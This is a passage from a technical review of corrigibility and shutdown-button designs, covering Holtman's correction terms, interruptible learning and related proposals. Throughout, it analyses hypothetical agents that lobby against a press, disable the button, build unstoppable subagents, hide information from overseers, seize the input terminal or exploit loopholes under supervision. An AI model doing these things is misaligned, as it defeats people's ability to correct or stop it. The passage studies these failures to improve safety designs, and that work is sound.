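The gate also shows how CC1 can fail. Suppose the modified agent can spend one step replacing R with R_N in its core. The lock would then open, and the plan would be worth 0.81 · 400 = 324, more than the 200 from staying. The TN agent would make the replacement, because it maximises R_N whether its core holds R or R_N. The modified agent would do the same if it expected no press. It would then be an ordinary base agent and would keep building petrol cars even if someone pressed the button. The improved correction protects the agent when the world's response depends on what its core contains, but not when the agent can gain by changing its core.

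In the comments under *New paper*, Holtman says that his agent's incentive to keep its safety layer can fail under a hostile attack. The Cat in his simulations makes this kind of attack by offering petrol cars in return for deleting the correction term. It affects the agent's behaviour before the agent accepts any offer.

The Cat arrives just before the third step with an offer of six cars. In one run, Holtman gave the agent a lobbying power of 1.5. It lobbied for an earlier press in both of the first two steps, then took the bribe, and the press came immediately afterwards. With a lobbying power of 4, the agent built petrol cars once and lobbied once, and the press came before the Cat arrived. In both runs the core was still intact when the agent began to lobby, and a base agent would have built petrol cars instead. The agent foresees that its reward function may soon change, so it tries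 to ensure that its successor will do well by the present one. The equality can therefore fail while the core is still intact, if the core might be lost later.

In his second paper of 2020, Holtman suggests physical ways to make such a loss unlikely. He puts the core in a separate building, away from the factory, with five metres of mostly empty space around it. Sensors on the core monitor this space, and the reward function imposes a penalty if anything enters. He also caps the reward for cars at about twice the expected production, so that a moderate penalty can outweigh anything the agent might gain by tampering. In our factory the cap would be 40 a step, or 400 in total, so any penalty above 400 would be enough.

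These measures make a loss of the core less likely, but they can't provide the certainty that C1 and CC1 require. Holtman says that the improved agent's behaviour when CC1 fails is not well understood.

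## Does acting like the base agent make an agent corrigible?

If the core is safe and nothing outside can read it, the modified agent takes exactly the action the base agent would take in every state before the press. If it also obeys after the press, it meets the first and fifth of the 2015 requirements. The other three forbid the agent to prevent the press, to cause it, or to build subagents that disobey shutdown commands. The modified agent meets these only as far as the base agent does, and the base agent ignores the button. It won't give up a single car to influence the button or to protect it.

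### Tampering for a tenth of a car

Holtman's agent presses or disables the button if doing so raises that step's production by 1 per cent, which is a tenth of a car, worth 0.2. In the endless factory, pressing or disabling the button is then worth 20.2 + 0.9 · 200 = 200.2, while leaving it alone is worth 200.

People would see a large difference between the two. After an early press, the factory builds fewer petrol cars, but if the button is disabled, it builds petrol cars for as long as it runs, whatever people decide. The agent has no preference because the correction term makes a future with a press worth exactly as much as a future without one.

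Since the reward function doesn't separate the two cases, Holtman turns to hardware, especially to making the button hard to disable. In his example, an operations centre regularly sends the agent a signed message permitting it to keep using R_N. If the messages stop, the agent's core treats this as a button press. To disable such a button, the agent would have to keep the messages coming, either by cracking the encryption or by attacking the centre to steal the key. Both would use resources that could have gone into making cars. The program that checks the messages is inside the core, which the agent already has a reason to protect.

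This is sensible engineering, but no theorem guarantees the second and third requirements, which depend on how much effort tampering takes. Holtman claims only a high likelihood that such measures will work. Tampering may also take less effort as the agent gets better at breaking codes.

### Improvements that never build a car

In another test, the agent can stop production for one step to improve its assembly line, which can then build 20 petrol cars per step instead of ten. The agent knows that people will press the button after the sixth step. Holtman offered the improvement once in each run, at different times. The agent accepted when the offer came in step 3, 4, 5 or 6. When it accepted in step 6, it gave up ten cars for an improvement that it never used.

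The endless factory shows why. The improved line builds twenty petrol cars a step, which earn 40, so it is worth 400 to an agent that builds petrol cars for ever. One step before the press, the corrected agent values the improvement at 0.9 · 400 = 360 and ordinary production at 200. But if we count only the cars the factory will really build, ordinary production is worth 110 and the improvement 90.

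The agent also declines upgrades that would gain more than they lose. In step 3, Holtman offered it an upgrade that would let it build 15 electric cars per step instead of ten, and it declined. Before the press, 15 electric cars earn less than ten petrol cars. After the press, the upgrade would add 5 a step, worth 50 in total when electric production begins. By our calculation for the endless factory, this makes up for the lost step of petrol production if electric production begins at most eight steps later, since 50 · 0.9^8 is about 21.5. In Holtman's test it began four steps later. The agent accepted only upgrades that allowed at least 25 electric cars per step, and then it switched to electric cars at once, before anyone had asked for them.

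In his 2020 paper, Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness. He compares the agent to a government agency that keeps granting subsidies for solar panels until the day the policy changes, although its civil servants know the grants are failing. Companies do something similar when they declare the risk of cancellation outside a project's scope. The project team then plans for a fixed budget and goal, and spends nothing on lobbying senior managers to continue the project.

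The comparison is a good defence of the useless assembly line. An agent that planned for the real future would have saved the ten cars, but it would also have lobbied against the button press. Ignoring the real future wastes the cars but also keeps people in control. This is harder to defend when the agent neglects something that people will need after they have used that control.

### Losses that the correction makes good

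In Holtman's upkeep test, the corrected agent without the extra term g won't give up one petrol car to save the electric-car line. After the button press, it builds electric cars as intended for three steps, but then the line fails and the factory stands idle for the rest of the run.

The agent has obeyed R_S as well as it still could, so this doesn't violate the requirement to obey the button. It had no reason to prevent the failure because the correction term subtracts the factory's value under R_S at the moment of the press, so any drop in that value increases the correction by the same amount.

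Subagents raise the same problem. Suppose the agent can build a second production line, run by a subagent, that makes ten more petrol cars per step. It can choose a version that stops when it receives a signal or, for the same cost, one that can't be stopped. Without a correction term, Holtman's agent builds the stoppable version, because it foresees that petrol cars will count against it after the press. The corrected agent is indifferent between the two versions. The table gives our figures for the endless factory at the moment of the press.

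| Factory at the press | Value under R_S | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric line in good order | 100 | 200 − 100 = 100 | 200 |
| Electric line about to fail after three steps | 27.1 | 200 − 27.1 = 172.9 | 200 |
| Second line, stoppable | 80 | 400 − 80 = 320 | 400 |
| Second line, unstoppable | −100 | 400 + 100 = 500 | 400 |

(The stoppable line is worth 80 under R_S, not 100, because the signal takes one step to arrive and the line builds ten more petrol cars in the meantime.)

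One possible remedy is to give the agent slightly less than the full correction, so that it cares a little about what happens after the press. When Holtman gave it 90 per cent, the agent built the stoppable line but also began to lobby. The endless factory shows the same trade-off. At the press, the stoppable line leaves the agent with 80 + 288 = 368 and the unstoppable one with 350, so it prefers the stoppable line. But it also prefers to delay the press, because a future without one is worth 400. One step before the press, building cars is worth 40 + 0.9 · 368 = 371.2, while lobbying for one step's delay and then building cars is worth 38 + 0.9 · 371.2 = 372.1.

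### Changing the agent that is copied

Holtman concludes that the 2015 list is incomplete and adds a sixth requirement, that the agent must have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators it will need for its shutdown behaviour to be minimally successful. He meets it with the repair term g, a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever an agent with only R_S could earn less than 5 from the present state of the factory. This threshold is half of what the electric line earns in one step. Because g is part of the base agent's reward, R_N + g replaces R_N in the correction term as well.

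If the electric line fails permanently, the penalty recurs in every step. In the endless factory, the penalties total 10,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 100,000, valued at the moment of the failure, so the agent gives up one petrol car to prevent it. The repair term also determines which of the two subagents the agent chooses. The unstoppable line gives the factory a value of −100 under R_S, which triggers the penalty, while the stoppable line gives it a value of 80, which doesn't.

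The safety comes from changing the base agent, and imitation only transfers it to the imitating agent. By making that change, the designers give up exact imitation of the agent they originally wrote to do the job.

In Holtman's tests the difference is slight, but the definition of g doesn't guarantee that. All the petrol cars the factory could ever build are worth 200, so the agent would stop petrol production if that were the only way to save the electric line, even while people still wanted petrol cars. The threshold can also be too low. An electric line that had decayed until it could build only one car per step would still be worth 10 under R_S, so the agent would not give up a single petrol car to save the other nine-tenths of the line's capacity.

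The 2020 design extends the repair term to goals that people might upload later. Holtman adds a penalty for each of a long list of possible reward functions, so that the factory could, for instance, convert quickly to making paperclips. These penalties are part of the payload, so people can adjust them through the terminal, but they still have to guess which abilities they may one day want.

The repair term also doesn't cover everything the agent might build, because the term depends on what R_S measures. Holtman gives the example of a subagent that makes only petrol engines. R_S counts finished cars, so an unstoppable engine factory triggers no penalty. Adding a penalty for unstoppable subagents would require defining "subagent" and "stopped". Suppose the agent has subsidised a hobby club whose members build engines for the agent's cars. After the press, the agent should presumably end the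 subsidy, but it isn't clear that it should disband the club or prevent the members from starting another with their own money.

For such cases, Holtman relies on an incentive he expects capable agents to have anyway. An agent that is unsure what it will need next month should prefer subagents that it can stop and reassign. His claim to meet the fourth requirement assumes that this incentive is strong enough. That assumption seems plausible for a subagent with a temporary job, but it is weaker for one whose job will last as long as R_N does, because the corrected agent plans as if R_N will last forever. Holtman also notes that building an unstoppable subagent can be a winning move in some competitive situations.

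### Does the repair term reward a press?

One reader who worked through the design online concluded that the correction term had brought back the original problem. On this reading, g makes shutting down more rewarding after a press, but the correction term does not account for this change. An agent with enough lobbying power would therefore try to make the press happen sooner.

Holtman replied that g gives the agent no incentive to press the button, since otherwise the agent would have lobbied in the upkeep simulation and his proof would have failed. The proof is the better evidence, because the simulation used only a single, moderate level of lobbying power and the objection was about high levels.

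The reader seems to have put g in the wrong place. It belongs to the base reward, which applies before the press, and the correction includes it. For example, suppose a factory's electric line has already failed for good. Without a press, the agent faces the penalty in every step, so its future is worth 200 − 100,000 = −99,800. If a press only ended the penalty, the agent would have a strong incentive to cause one. But the correction at the press is V(R_N + g) − V(R_S) = −99,800 − 0, so the future after a press is also worth −99,800. The objection would be right about a design that left g out of the correction.

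### Lobbying for other reasons

A press can have consequences that even an agent with a permanent goal would want to avoid, such as the suppliers cutting their deliveries in the earlier example. The second toy world in Holtman's 2020 paper is more troubling because the agent's imagined disobedience provokes the reaction.

In this world, people upload a new reward function that favours electric cars. If the factory keeps building petrol cars, they conclude that something is broken. After three steps they attack the factory and permanently disable the equipment for petrol cars, leaving the electric line intact. The agent can lobby to delay the upload and to delay the attack.

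The attack never happens in reality, because the agent obeys the upload. But the payment it receives at the upload depends on what a base agent would earn from then on, and a base agent would ignore the upload and be attacked. In the endless factory, suppose for the moment that lobbying can't delay the attack. The base agent would build petrol cars for three steps and would then have only the electric line, worth 100 by R_N. At the upload its future is worth

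20 + 18 + 16.2 + 0.729 · 100 = 127.1.

The correction therefore raises the modified agent's total to 127.1, not 200. One step before the upload, building petrol cars is worth 20 + 0.9 · 127.1 = 134.4, and lobbying for one step's delay is worth 18 + 0.9 · 134.4 = 139. So the agent lobbies, and it is still copying the base agent, which would lobby too.

In Holtman's simulation, the agent lobbied against the upload at powers between 0.4 and 0.8, but not at 0.3 or below, nor at 1, 2 or 5. A weak agent gains too little from lobbying, while a strong one loses less from the upload because it can keep putting off the attack in the imagined future. The same effect occurs in our factory if each act of lobbying delays the attack by one step. The base agent's future at the upload is then worth 183.8. Building cars before the upload is worth 185.4 and lobbying 184.9, so the agent no longer lobbies.

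Holtman finds it encouraging that the safety layer becomes more robust as the agent becomes more powerful, but the reason is less encouraging. The powerful agent leaves the upload alone because it calculates that it could hold people off almost indefinitely if it disobeyed.

According to Holtman, an agent like this provably satisfies all six requirements and yet does some "lobbying for other reasons". Whether it satisfies all six depends on how one reads the second, which taken literally forbids any incentive to prevent the button press. This agent has such an incentive. Holtman's argument that his agents meet the second requirement assumes that R_N gives even the base agent no reason to manipulate the button. Here R_N counts only cars, but the base agent still has such a reason because of how people react. Designers therefore can't confirm the assumption by inspecting the reward function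 alone.

### Indifference to whoever holds the terminal

The 2020 paper contains a second formal property, S2, alongside the statement S1 that the agent acts as if it had only the current payload. S2 says that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals from the input terminal. To make this precise, Holtman compares two worlds that differ only in how the signal is controlled. Write the state as ihx, where i is the payload now in force, h the previous one, and x everything else. In world k, which is either 1 or 2, the probability of moving to i′h′x′ after action a is

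P_k = I_k(i′ | ihx, a) · X(x′ | ihx, a) if h′ = i, and 0 otherwise.

The factor I_k describes how the next signal arises and may differ between the worlds. The factor X describes the rest of the world and is the same in both. S2 states that in every state ihx, the agent takes the same action in both worlds. The proof needs the isolation condition that X(x′ | ihx, a) does not depend on i or h, which means that changing the signal inside the core can affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions.

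The agent in the second toy world satisfies S2 but still lobbies, because i is only the digital copy of the signal inside the agent's core. The physical terminal, people's use of it and their memory of having used it all belong to x. The people in that world attack because they remember an upload and still see petrol cars leaving the factory. The agent is indifferent to which signal arrives, but not to what people do after sending it. Because the terminal belongs to x, S2 also wouldn't stop the agent from taking it apart for spare parts.

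Indifference to "who or what" controls the signal also has a drawback. The factory's owners could control the terminal in one of the two worlds and a thief could control it in the other. Under S2, the agent acts identically in both, so the property gives it no reason to keep the thief out.

Holtman accepts the limits of S2 because he sees no way to measure manipulation directly, and S2 does not require it. A designer could build a sensor that detects when the agent's robots restrain a person walking towards the terminal, and penalise the agent for that, but nobody can build a sensor that detects every form of manipulation.

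### What people need in order to be in control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, start from the people instead of the base agent. Their example is a future chatbot trained to keep its user talking. It first chooses whether to manipulate the user. The user then asks it to shut down or lets it continue, and the chatbot chooses whether to obey. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

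- It is obedient. If the user asks for a shutdown, the agent and all its subagents are certain to shut down. This must hold even for requests that the user would not normally make.
- It ensures that the user is vigilant. A vigilant user asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information available, stopping the agent has a higher expected utility for people than letting it continue.
- It is cautious. If it were shut down, the expected utility for people would be at least zero, which is defined as a neutral level. This prevents the agent from escaping shutdown by making itself indispensable.

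Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions gives people an expected utility of at least zero. They also show that an agent can benefit people without being under their control. For example, the chatbot could manipulate its user into asking for the opposite of what the user wants, then do the opposite of what the user asks, so the user gets the right result. But if the user's values change so that they care only about being obeyed, the same behaviour has a utility of −1, while shutting down would have had a utility of 0.

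Agents with a compensating reward do poorly by these standards. Following Soares and colleagues, Carey and Everitt note that such an agent may have no incentive to preserve equipment used only during shutdown, to ensure that it receives correct instructions, or to avoid creating subagents that disobey. Their own theorem about the 2015 correction guarantees only that the agent obeys the requests it receives. Even this requires strong assumptions, which presuppose much of what was in doubt. One is that an agent pursuing R_N as if nobody could press the button will leave people vigilant. Another is that the agent will still be able to shut down, whatever it does first.

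Holtman's repair term covers the equipment but not the instructions. In the car factory, people press the button once they have discovered the drawbacks of petrol cars. Suppose the factory's own records would reveal these drawbacks straight away, but publishing them would mean making one fewer petrol car. The base agent gains nothing by publishing the records, so the corrected agent doesn't publish them either, and people take longer to find out. The agent hasn't lied or lobbied, and it will obey when people press the button, but they were not vigilant in the meantime and the agent did nothing to help them.

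Carey and Everitt also examine causal indifference, a variant in which the agent prepares for both possible instructions while ignoring its own influence on which one it gets. The agent then has a reason to stay able to obey and to avoid building disobedient subagents, but it still has no reason to inform people properly.

The definitions of vigilance and caution are more useful for testing designs than for building them, because both refer to people's true utility function. If designers could write that function down, they could have the agent maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

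### Is the formal property too narrow?

Some critics think that proofs like Holtman's answer the wrong question. One, responding online to the 2019 paper, argued that it shows only that an agent in a known environment is indifferent to an event its designers have already identified for it, the press of a button. The critic uses "corrigibility" to mean a way of thinking in which the agent recognises that its own motives may be flawed beyond repair and therefore defers to people. The critic also asked how an agent could tell a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it.

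Holtman answered that any press of the button should stop his agent, whatever the cause, because he doesn't trust a learned system to distinguish people from rocks in every emergency. He accepts that this may cause accidental shutdowns. He agreed that he wouldn't know how to express that broader kind of humility mathematically. His paper claims only the listed properties, under stated conditions, and he offers them as a way to reduce risk, not eliminate it.

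This is a fair defence of the theorem, and the answer about the rock is convincing. But the formal property is too narrow, and one can see this without a theory of humility. The agent in the second toy world has this property and still works against the people trying to correct it.

Max Harms thinks corrigibility should be an agent's only goal, and rejects adding it to an agent that has some other goal. The car factory example makes this view attractive. An agent whose only aim was to remain correctable would have no interest of its own in a tenth of a car. It would build petrol cars because people had asked for them, maintain the electric line because they might ask for electric cars next, and publish the records.

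However, somebody would have to specify this goal, and an error in it would affect everything the agent did. Holtman's method avoids this problem by adding a safety layer to any reward function. (Other designs keep the base goal but rank safety above it.) Yet his conclusions partly agree with Harms. He argues that R_S should make the agent quickly accept authorised changes to R_N, rather than describe a complete shutdown, which is very hard to define in advance. Once the button was pressed, such an agent would have the goal of being corrected, but until then it would still be copying an agent that cares only about cars.

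## Can an agent plan or learn as if the correction will never come?

A correction term compensates the agent for what it loses when the button is pressed. Several other methods instead change how the agent plans or learns, so that the prospect of a press doesn't affect its choice of action. Like the ignorant value function, these methods leave something true about the future out of the calculation, and what each one leaves out determines how it fails.

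### Events the agent cannot affect

Armstrong and O'Rourke call one of these methods effective disbelief. An agent that believed a coin could never land heads would bet against heads at any odds. An agent with accurate beliefs would make the same bets if its total reward were a constant c whenever the coin landed heads. It can't change its reward in those futures, so it plans for the others.

The proof requires the event to be unriggable. This means that after any history, the probability of the event is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. Let Z be the event, q its probability, and D(π) the expected reward from policy π if Z does not happen. An agent that disbelieves in Z maximises D(π). The agent with the constant reward maximises

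q · c + (1 − q) · D(π).

The policy affects neither q nor c, so if q is below 1, both agents rank all policies in the same order.

In the concert example, a human checks one guest in a hundred at random. Let Z be the event that nobody checks. A robot whose reward is constant when Z occurs acts as if a check were certain. Refusing a wristband is always worth 0. Giving one to a guest who looks adult is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, because the robot either sells a drink later or incurs a penalty. Giving one to a guest who looks too young is worth −1/3. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to guests who look adult, instead of to everyone.

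A shutdown button is harder to handle because the agent can influence whether it is pressed. In the two-step factory, suppose the total reward is c whenever someone presses the button. Building petrol cars first is worth 0.5c + 0.5 · 40, and lobbying first is worth 0.1c + 0.9 · 38. The probability of a press now depends on the policy, so it no longer drops out of the comparison. If c is below 35.5, the agent lobbies to make a press less likely. If it could also spend 2 to raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent, it would do so for any c above 40.5. A constant between 35.5 and 40.5 removes both incentives here, but it stops working when the agent's prospects change, as they do for the lottery winner.

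An agent can sometimes manipulate even an unriggable press. In our own example, the coin toss is again worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails, and people will press the button with probability 1/2 whatever the coin does. Before the toss, the agent can install a device that causes the button to be pressed on tails but not on heads. The probability of a press is still 1/2, so the press meets the definition, but the device raises D from 5 to 10. The agent therefore installs it, as would an agent that believed the button would never be pressed.

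Effective disbelief therefore satisfies the maximising reading in the no-press sense, including its tendency to favour bad bets. It doesn't satisfy the imitation reading, because the base agent would use the coin's real odds.

Armstrong and O'Rourke can turn a riggable event into an unriggable one by asking whether it would have happened if the agent had always followed some default policy. The answer depends only on how the world started, so the agent can't change it. In the factory, the reward could depend on whether people would have pressed the button if the agent had never lobbied. But then a real press, made because of something the agent did, might not affect the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this method doesn't help where people want the event to give them actual control.

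A constant reward also leaves the agent with no goal after the button press. It gets c whether it builds electric cars, builds petrol cars or does nothing, so something other than this reward must make it obey.

### Planning in a world without the stop mechanism

In counterfactual planning, obedience comes from a separate rule in the agent's program. Holtman distinguishes the learning world, where the agent acts and collects observations, from the planning world, a model in which it works out what to do. At each step, the agent uses its record of observations, o, to learn a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It builds a planning world that starts in the current state s, uses this function to determine each next state, and gives the base reward. It then finds the best policy for the planning world, π_p, and performs the action π_p(s) in the real world.

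His safety interlock agent also has an operating mode m, which a button press switches from "go" to "stop" for good. Its rule is

π(o, s, m) = π_p(s) if m is "go",

π(o, s, m) = do nothing if m is "stop".

The planning world has no mode. People there can still press the button, but the press doesn't stop the imagined agent from acting.

The corresponding base agent has no interlock and always follows the rule π(o, s) = π_p(s). While the mode is "go", the two rules are the same, so both agents take the same action given the same record and state. Holtman had to prove this equality for his correction term, but here it is part of the definition. One step before a press in the car factory, the interlock agent therefore builds petrol cars and doesn't lobby. When people press the button, the agent stops. Holtman suggests that a more advanced design could follow a prepared shutdown policy instead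 of doing nothing, which in the factory would mean building electric cars.

In Holtman's diagrams, the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on the core, so the imitation and maximising readings agree. If the gate from the earlier example did read the core, the agent could learn from its own record that the gate stays shut. It would then remain in the factory, as the maximising reading requires. A base agent would have learned from its own record that the gate opens.

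The interlock agent is a version of the two-rule agent that Holtman's critic suggested, and like that agent it expects no loss from destroying its own stop mechanism. It also has no direct reason to remove the interlock, but it might damage the interlock for spare parts, through an error in its learned model, or during random exploration.

Holtman also describes an indirect reason to block the stop button. An agent that makes paperclips might plan to threaten people until they help it. The threats would be more likely to work if the agent first blocked access to the button, because the people in its planning world, like real people, expect the button to work. As a partial defence, he adds an interlock that stops the agent when the expected utility of its plan exceeds a limit. The interlock doesn't stop a dangerous plan whose expected utility is below that limit.

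A common objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the interlock limits its reward, and remove it. Holtman replies that only the agent in the planning world maximises that reward, and that agent has no interlock to remove. The real agent can also be described as a maximiser if it gets a reward of 1 whenever it follows its own rule, but any behaviour is rational by that standard. Holtman's reply is a good answer to the claim that intelligence alone creates an incentive to remove the interlock. It doesn't show that a trained system would leave the interlock in place if its planning didn't keep the two worlds separate.

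The method also works for goals that people can replace. If rewards in the agent's planning world depend on reward functions uploaded later, the agent has a motive to upload a more generous one itself. Holtman points out that it would fight for control of the input terminal even with a 1 per cent chance of winning. In his safer version, every future step in the planning world is scored by the current reward function, so the agent gains nothing by taking over the terminal.

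The safer version behaves exactly like Holtman's earlier agent with the balancing term, so in that model the balancing term and the altered planning world specify the same behaviour. Holtman prefers the planning world because the diagram shows the agent's indifference directly, whereas the earlier design needed dense proofs. Both designs have the same faults, including the problem of people attacking a factory that ignores their upload.

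### Two subagents and one button

A planner can also take account of the press but ignore its causes. To do this, it uses an intervention, written do(…), which sets a variable in the model to a chosen value and cuts its links to its normal causes. In the coin toss, an arm that presses the button on tails raises E[U_N | no press] from 5 to 10, but E[U_N | do(no press)] stays at 5, because in the model the button stays up even if the coin lands tails and the arm moves.

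The design by johnswentworth applies two such interventions inside one machine. The machine acts twice, as in the 2015 model, and contains two subagents:

- The first maximises E[U_N | do(no press)]. It plans as though the button will stay up whatever anyone does.
- The second maximises E[U_S | do(press)]. It plans as though the button will go down whatever anyone does.

Either subagent can veto an action, in which case the machine takes a default action. The subagents can also make binding agreements. Each is sure it knows whether the button will be pressed, so each agrees that whichever turns out to be right will control the second action. The machine therefore follows U_S if the button is pressed and U_N otherwise. Neither subagent sees a reason to try to influence the button, because in its model nothing can affect whether the button is pressed.

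The second subagent also helps choose the first action, which can solve a problem that the correction term doesn't. In the earlier choice between a second production line that people can stop and an equally productive one that they can't, the first subagent is indifferent. The second expects the unstoppable line to keep building petrol cars after the press, so it vetoes that line if the default action would give a higher U_S.

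The drawback is that the machine no longer has to act like the base agent before the press. It takes the action that is best by U_N only if the second subagent does not veto it. In the two-step factory, suppose the default is to build nothing and U_S scores both steps. Building petrol cars in the first step then gives −20 + 10 = −10 by U_S, while the default gives 10, so the second subagent vetoes ordinary production. If U_S counts only what happens after the press, both actions give 10 and production can go ahead. johnswentworth acknowledges the general difficulty that the second subagent will veto everything else if doing nothing is already the best course by U_S.

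Several commenters object to the false predictions. The machine will bet that the button is independent of the person pressing it, and will lose money to anyone who knows better. One suggested remedy is a third subagent that has no say over actions but trades on the machine's internal betting market using an accurate model. Its author did not know whether this would bring back an incentive to influence the button. Another commenter doubts that designers could keep capable subagents so badly mistaken, and johnswentworth agrees that this is a drawback. (A proposal with a single agent, Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, aims at an agent that ignores the probabilities of different lifespans when it maximises expected utility.)

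Another worry is that the second subagent will block any investment whose benefits come only after the press would have happened. johnswentworth answers that this depends on U_S, which need not resemble U_N. The factory example supports this answer, because stopping for a step to improve the petrol line does not lower a U_S that counts only electric cars built after the press. The second subagent therefore has no reason to veto the stop.

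The objection about the number of subagents is harder to answer. If people can press the button at any of 25 steps, or never, the design needs 26 subagents, each with a veto. If they can give one of two instructions at every step, it needs a subagent for each of the 2^25 possible sequences, or about 34 million. Even if each subagent rarely uses its veto, at least one almost certainly will. A defender replied that neighbouring subagents become more alike as their number grows. This might answer the objection for the single-button version, but it seems less helpful when the instructions are unrelated.

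The subagents also don't protect the button. Both think its position is settled, so neither would veto an action that removed it. One critic argued that they would also let the wiring decay when the machine copied itself. johnswentworth replied that both want the machine to read the button correctly, since each expects the reading to favour it. This is convincing about the wire between the button and the machine, but it gives the machine no reason to keep the button within people's reach. The design also assumes that the subagents will bargain rather than attack each other to get rid of the vetoes.

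### Learning despite interruptions

All these designs plan with an explicit model. Many reinforcement learning agents instead learn from experience how much reward to expect from each action, so an interruption during training can change what they learn. *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* (Armstrong, 2016) uses "corrigibility" for safe changes to an agent's values and "interruptibility" for safe changes to its policy. An interruptible agent keeps its goal, but people sometimes take over its actions.

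Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, people shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot learns that going out often earns nothing, so it stays indoors. Discarding the interrupted episodes from its training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

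Their remedy is to have people change the robot's behaviour and leave its surroundings alone. When they interrupt it, a fixed policy π_INT takes over and might, for example, drive it indoors. To the learning algorithm, it looks as though the robot chose to go in. Let I(h) be 1 if the history h calls for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and let θ_t be the probability that the robot complies with the call at step t. A robot with policy π then chooses its actions from the mixture

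θ_t · I(h) · π_INT + (1 − θ_t · I(h)) · π.

The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_INT, there is some sequence θ_t rising to 1 for which

V(π*, h_t) − V(π, h_t) → 0 as t grows.

Here h_t is the history that the robot has produced, interruptions included, and π* is the best policy for the environment without interruptions. Both values assume that nobody interrupts again after step t. In other words, however often people have interrupted the robot, it must eventually do as well by its own policy as an agent that knew the task perfectly and expected no more interruptions. (A weaker version requires only the average difference to vanish.)

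This is the long-run version of the imitation reading, with the perfectly informed base agent as the standard. It is looser than Holtman's equality because it compares values rather than actions and allows any amount of bad behaviour early on.

An agent that maximises its reward given the interruptions fails this test. In a small example with a discount factor of 0.5, the agent can stay at A for 0.9 a step, or earn 1 by moving to B. Each step at B then earns 1, or 0 if people interrupt it. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 and staying for ever is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If people interrupt at B at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. The agent therefore stays for ever at A, where nobody interrupts it, and remains 0.2 below the standard.

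Whether a learning agent does the same depends on one term in its update rule. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. The maximum assumes that the agent will take its best action next, even if an interruption forces a different one. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the agent really takes next:

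r + γ · Q(s′, a′).

In the small example, Q-learning learns a value of 2 for moving, so it moves. Sarsa's estimate includes the interruptions and settles at 1.75 or less, so it stays. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They repair Sarsa by changing only its update, which now uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, regardless of what the interruption made the agent do.

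Q-learning uses no compensating reward. It falsely predicts that the agent will remain in control of its actions, which is the prediction behind the unchanged-goal sense of maximising. This prediction comes from the way Q-learning learns, whereas the planners have to be given a model that leaves out the button.

The theorem behind this guarantee lets the agent ignore some interruptions, because if they always succeeded from the start, the agent might never learn what lies beyond the point where people stop it. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the chance of ignoring an interruption after n visits to a state can be 1/√n, which is one in ten after 100 visits and falls to one in a hundred only after 10,000. Replacing the 1 with a smaller constant would reduce these chances, but the agent would also explore less. For an emergency stop, the early failures could matter more than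 anything the agent learns later.

The theorem also assumes a finite world in which the agent can reach any state from any other, so it doesn't cover permanent shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong prove the weaker version of their property for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment and may make mistakes it can't undo. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist interruption.

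"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy can be safely interruptible. It also suggests that safe interruptibility may not suit scheduled interruptions. If people stop a robot for an hour every night at 2 a.m., they want it to put down what it is carrying first, but an agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare.

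Learning in groups raises another problem, because an agent may learn from other agents' interruptions as well as its own (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

### Which learners adapt to modified actions

Interruptions are one of many ways an agent's action can differ from the one its policy selected. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes them all with one function, P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a occurs in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who inspects the agent's plans for other situations before letting it act. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies drones whose policies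 carry a memory from one step to the next, and still treats action modification as the closest formal model of an override.

Langlois and Everitt prove that an agent's response to having its actions modified depends on the equation its algorithm solves in the long run. Q-learning converges to the best policy for the unmodified environment, whatever P_A is. So does Virtual Sarsa, which samples the next action from the agent's own policy, as in the repaired Sarsa above. Ordinary Sarsa, which they call Empirical Sarsa, takes later modifications into account but ignores the one affecting its present action, and its equations sometimes have no solution. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, adapt to every modification.

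Virtual Sarsa, like Sarsa, learns about the policy it is following, but it still ignores modifications. This refutes what earlier experimenters had suspected, that the important difference was whether an algorithm learns about its own policy or about another one, as Q-learning does.

One of Langlois and Everitt's experiments gives the agent a task with a loophole. The agent first chooses between simulation and reality, but 10 per cent of the time, at random, it gets the other one. In simulation, doing the task honestly earns 0 and exploiting the loophole earns 1. In reality, doing it honestly earns 2 and exploiting the loophole earns 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in simulation. If the agent would exploit the loophole there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent gets −3.

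The table gives the results and those of two tests in small grid worlds. In one, the agent can disable an off switch on its way to a goal. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. We calculated the average rewards.

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
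| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | reality | honest | exploits | 2.7 | yes | no |

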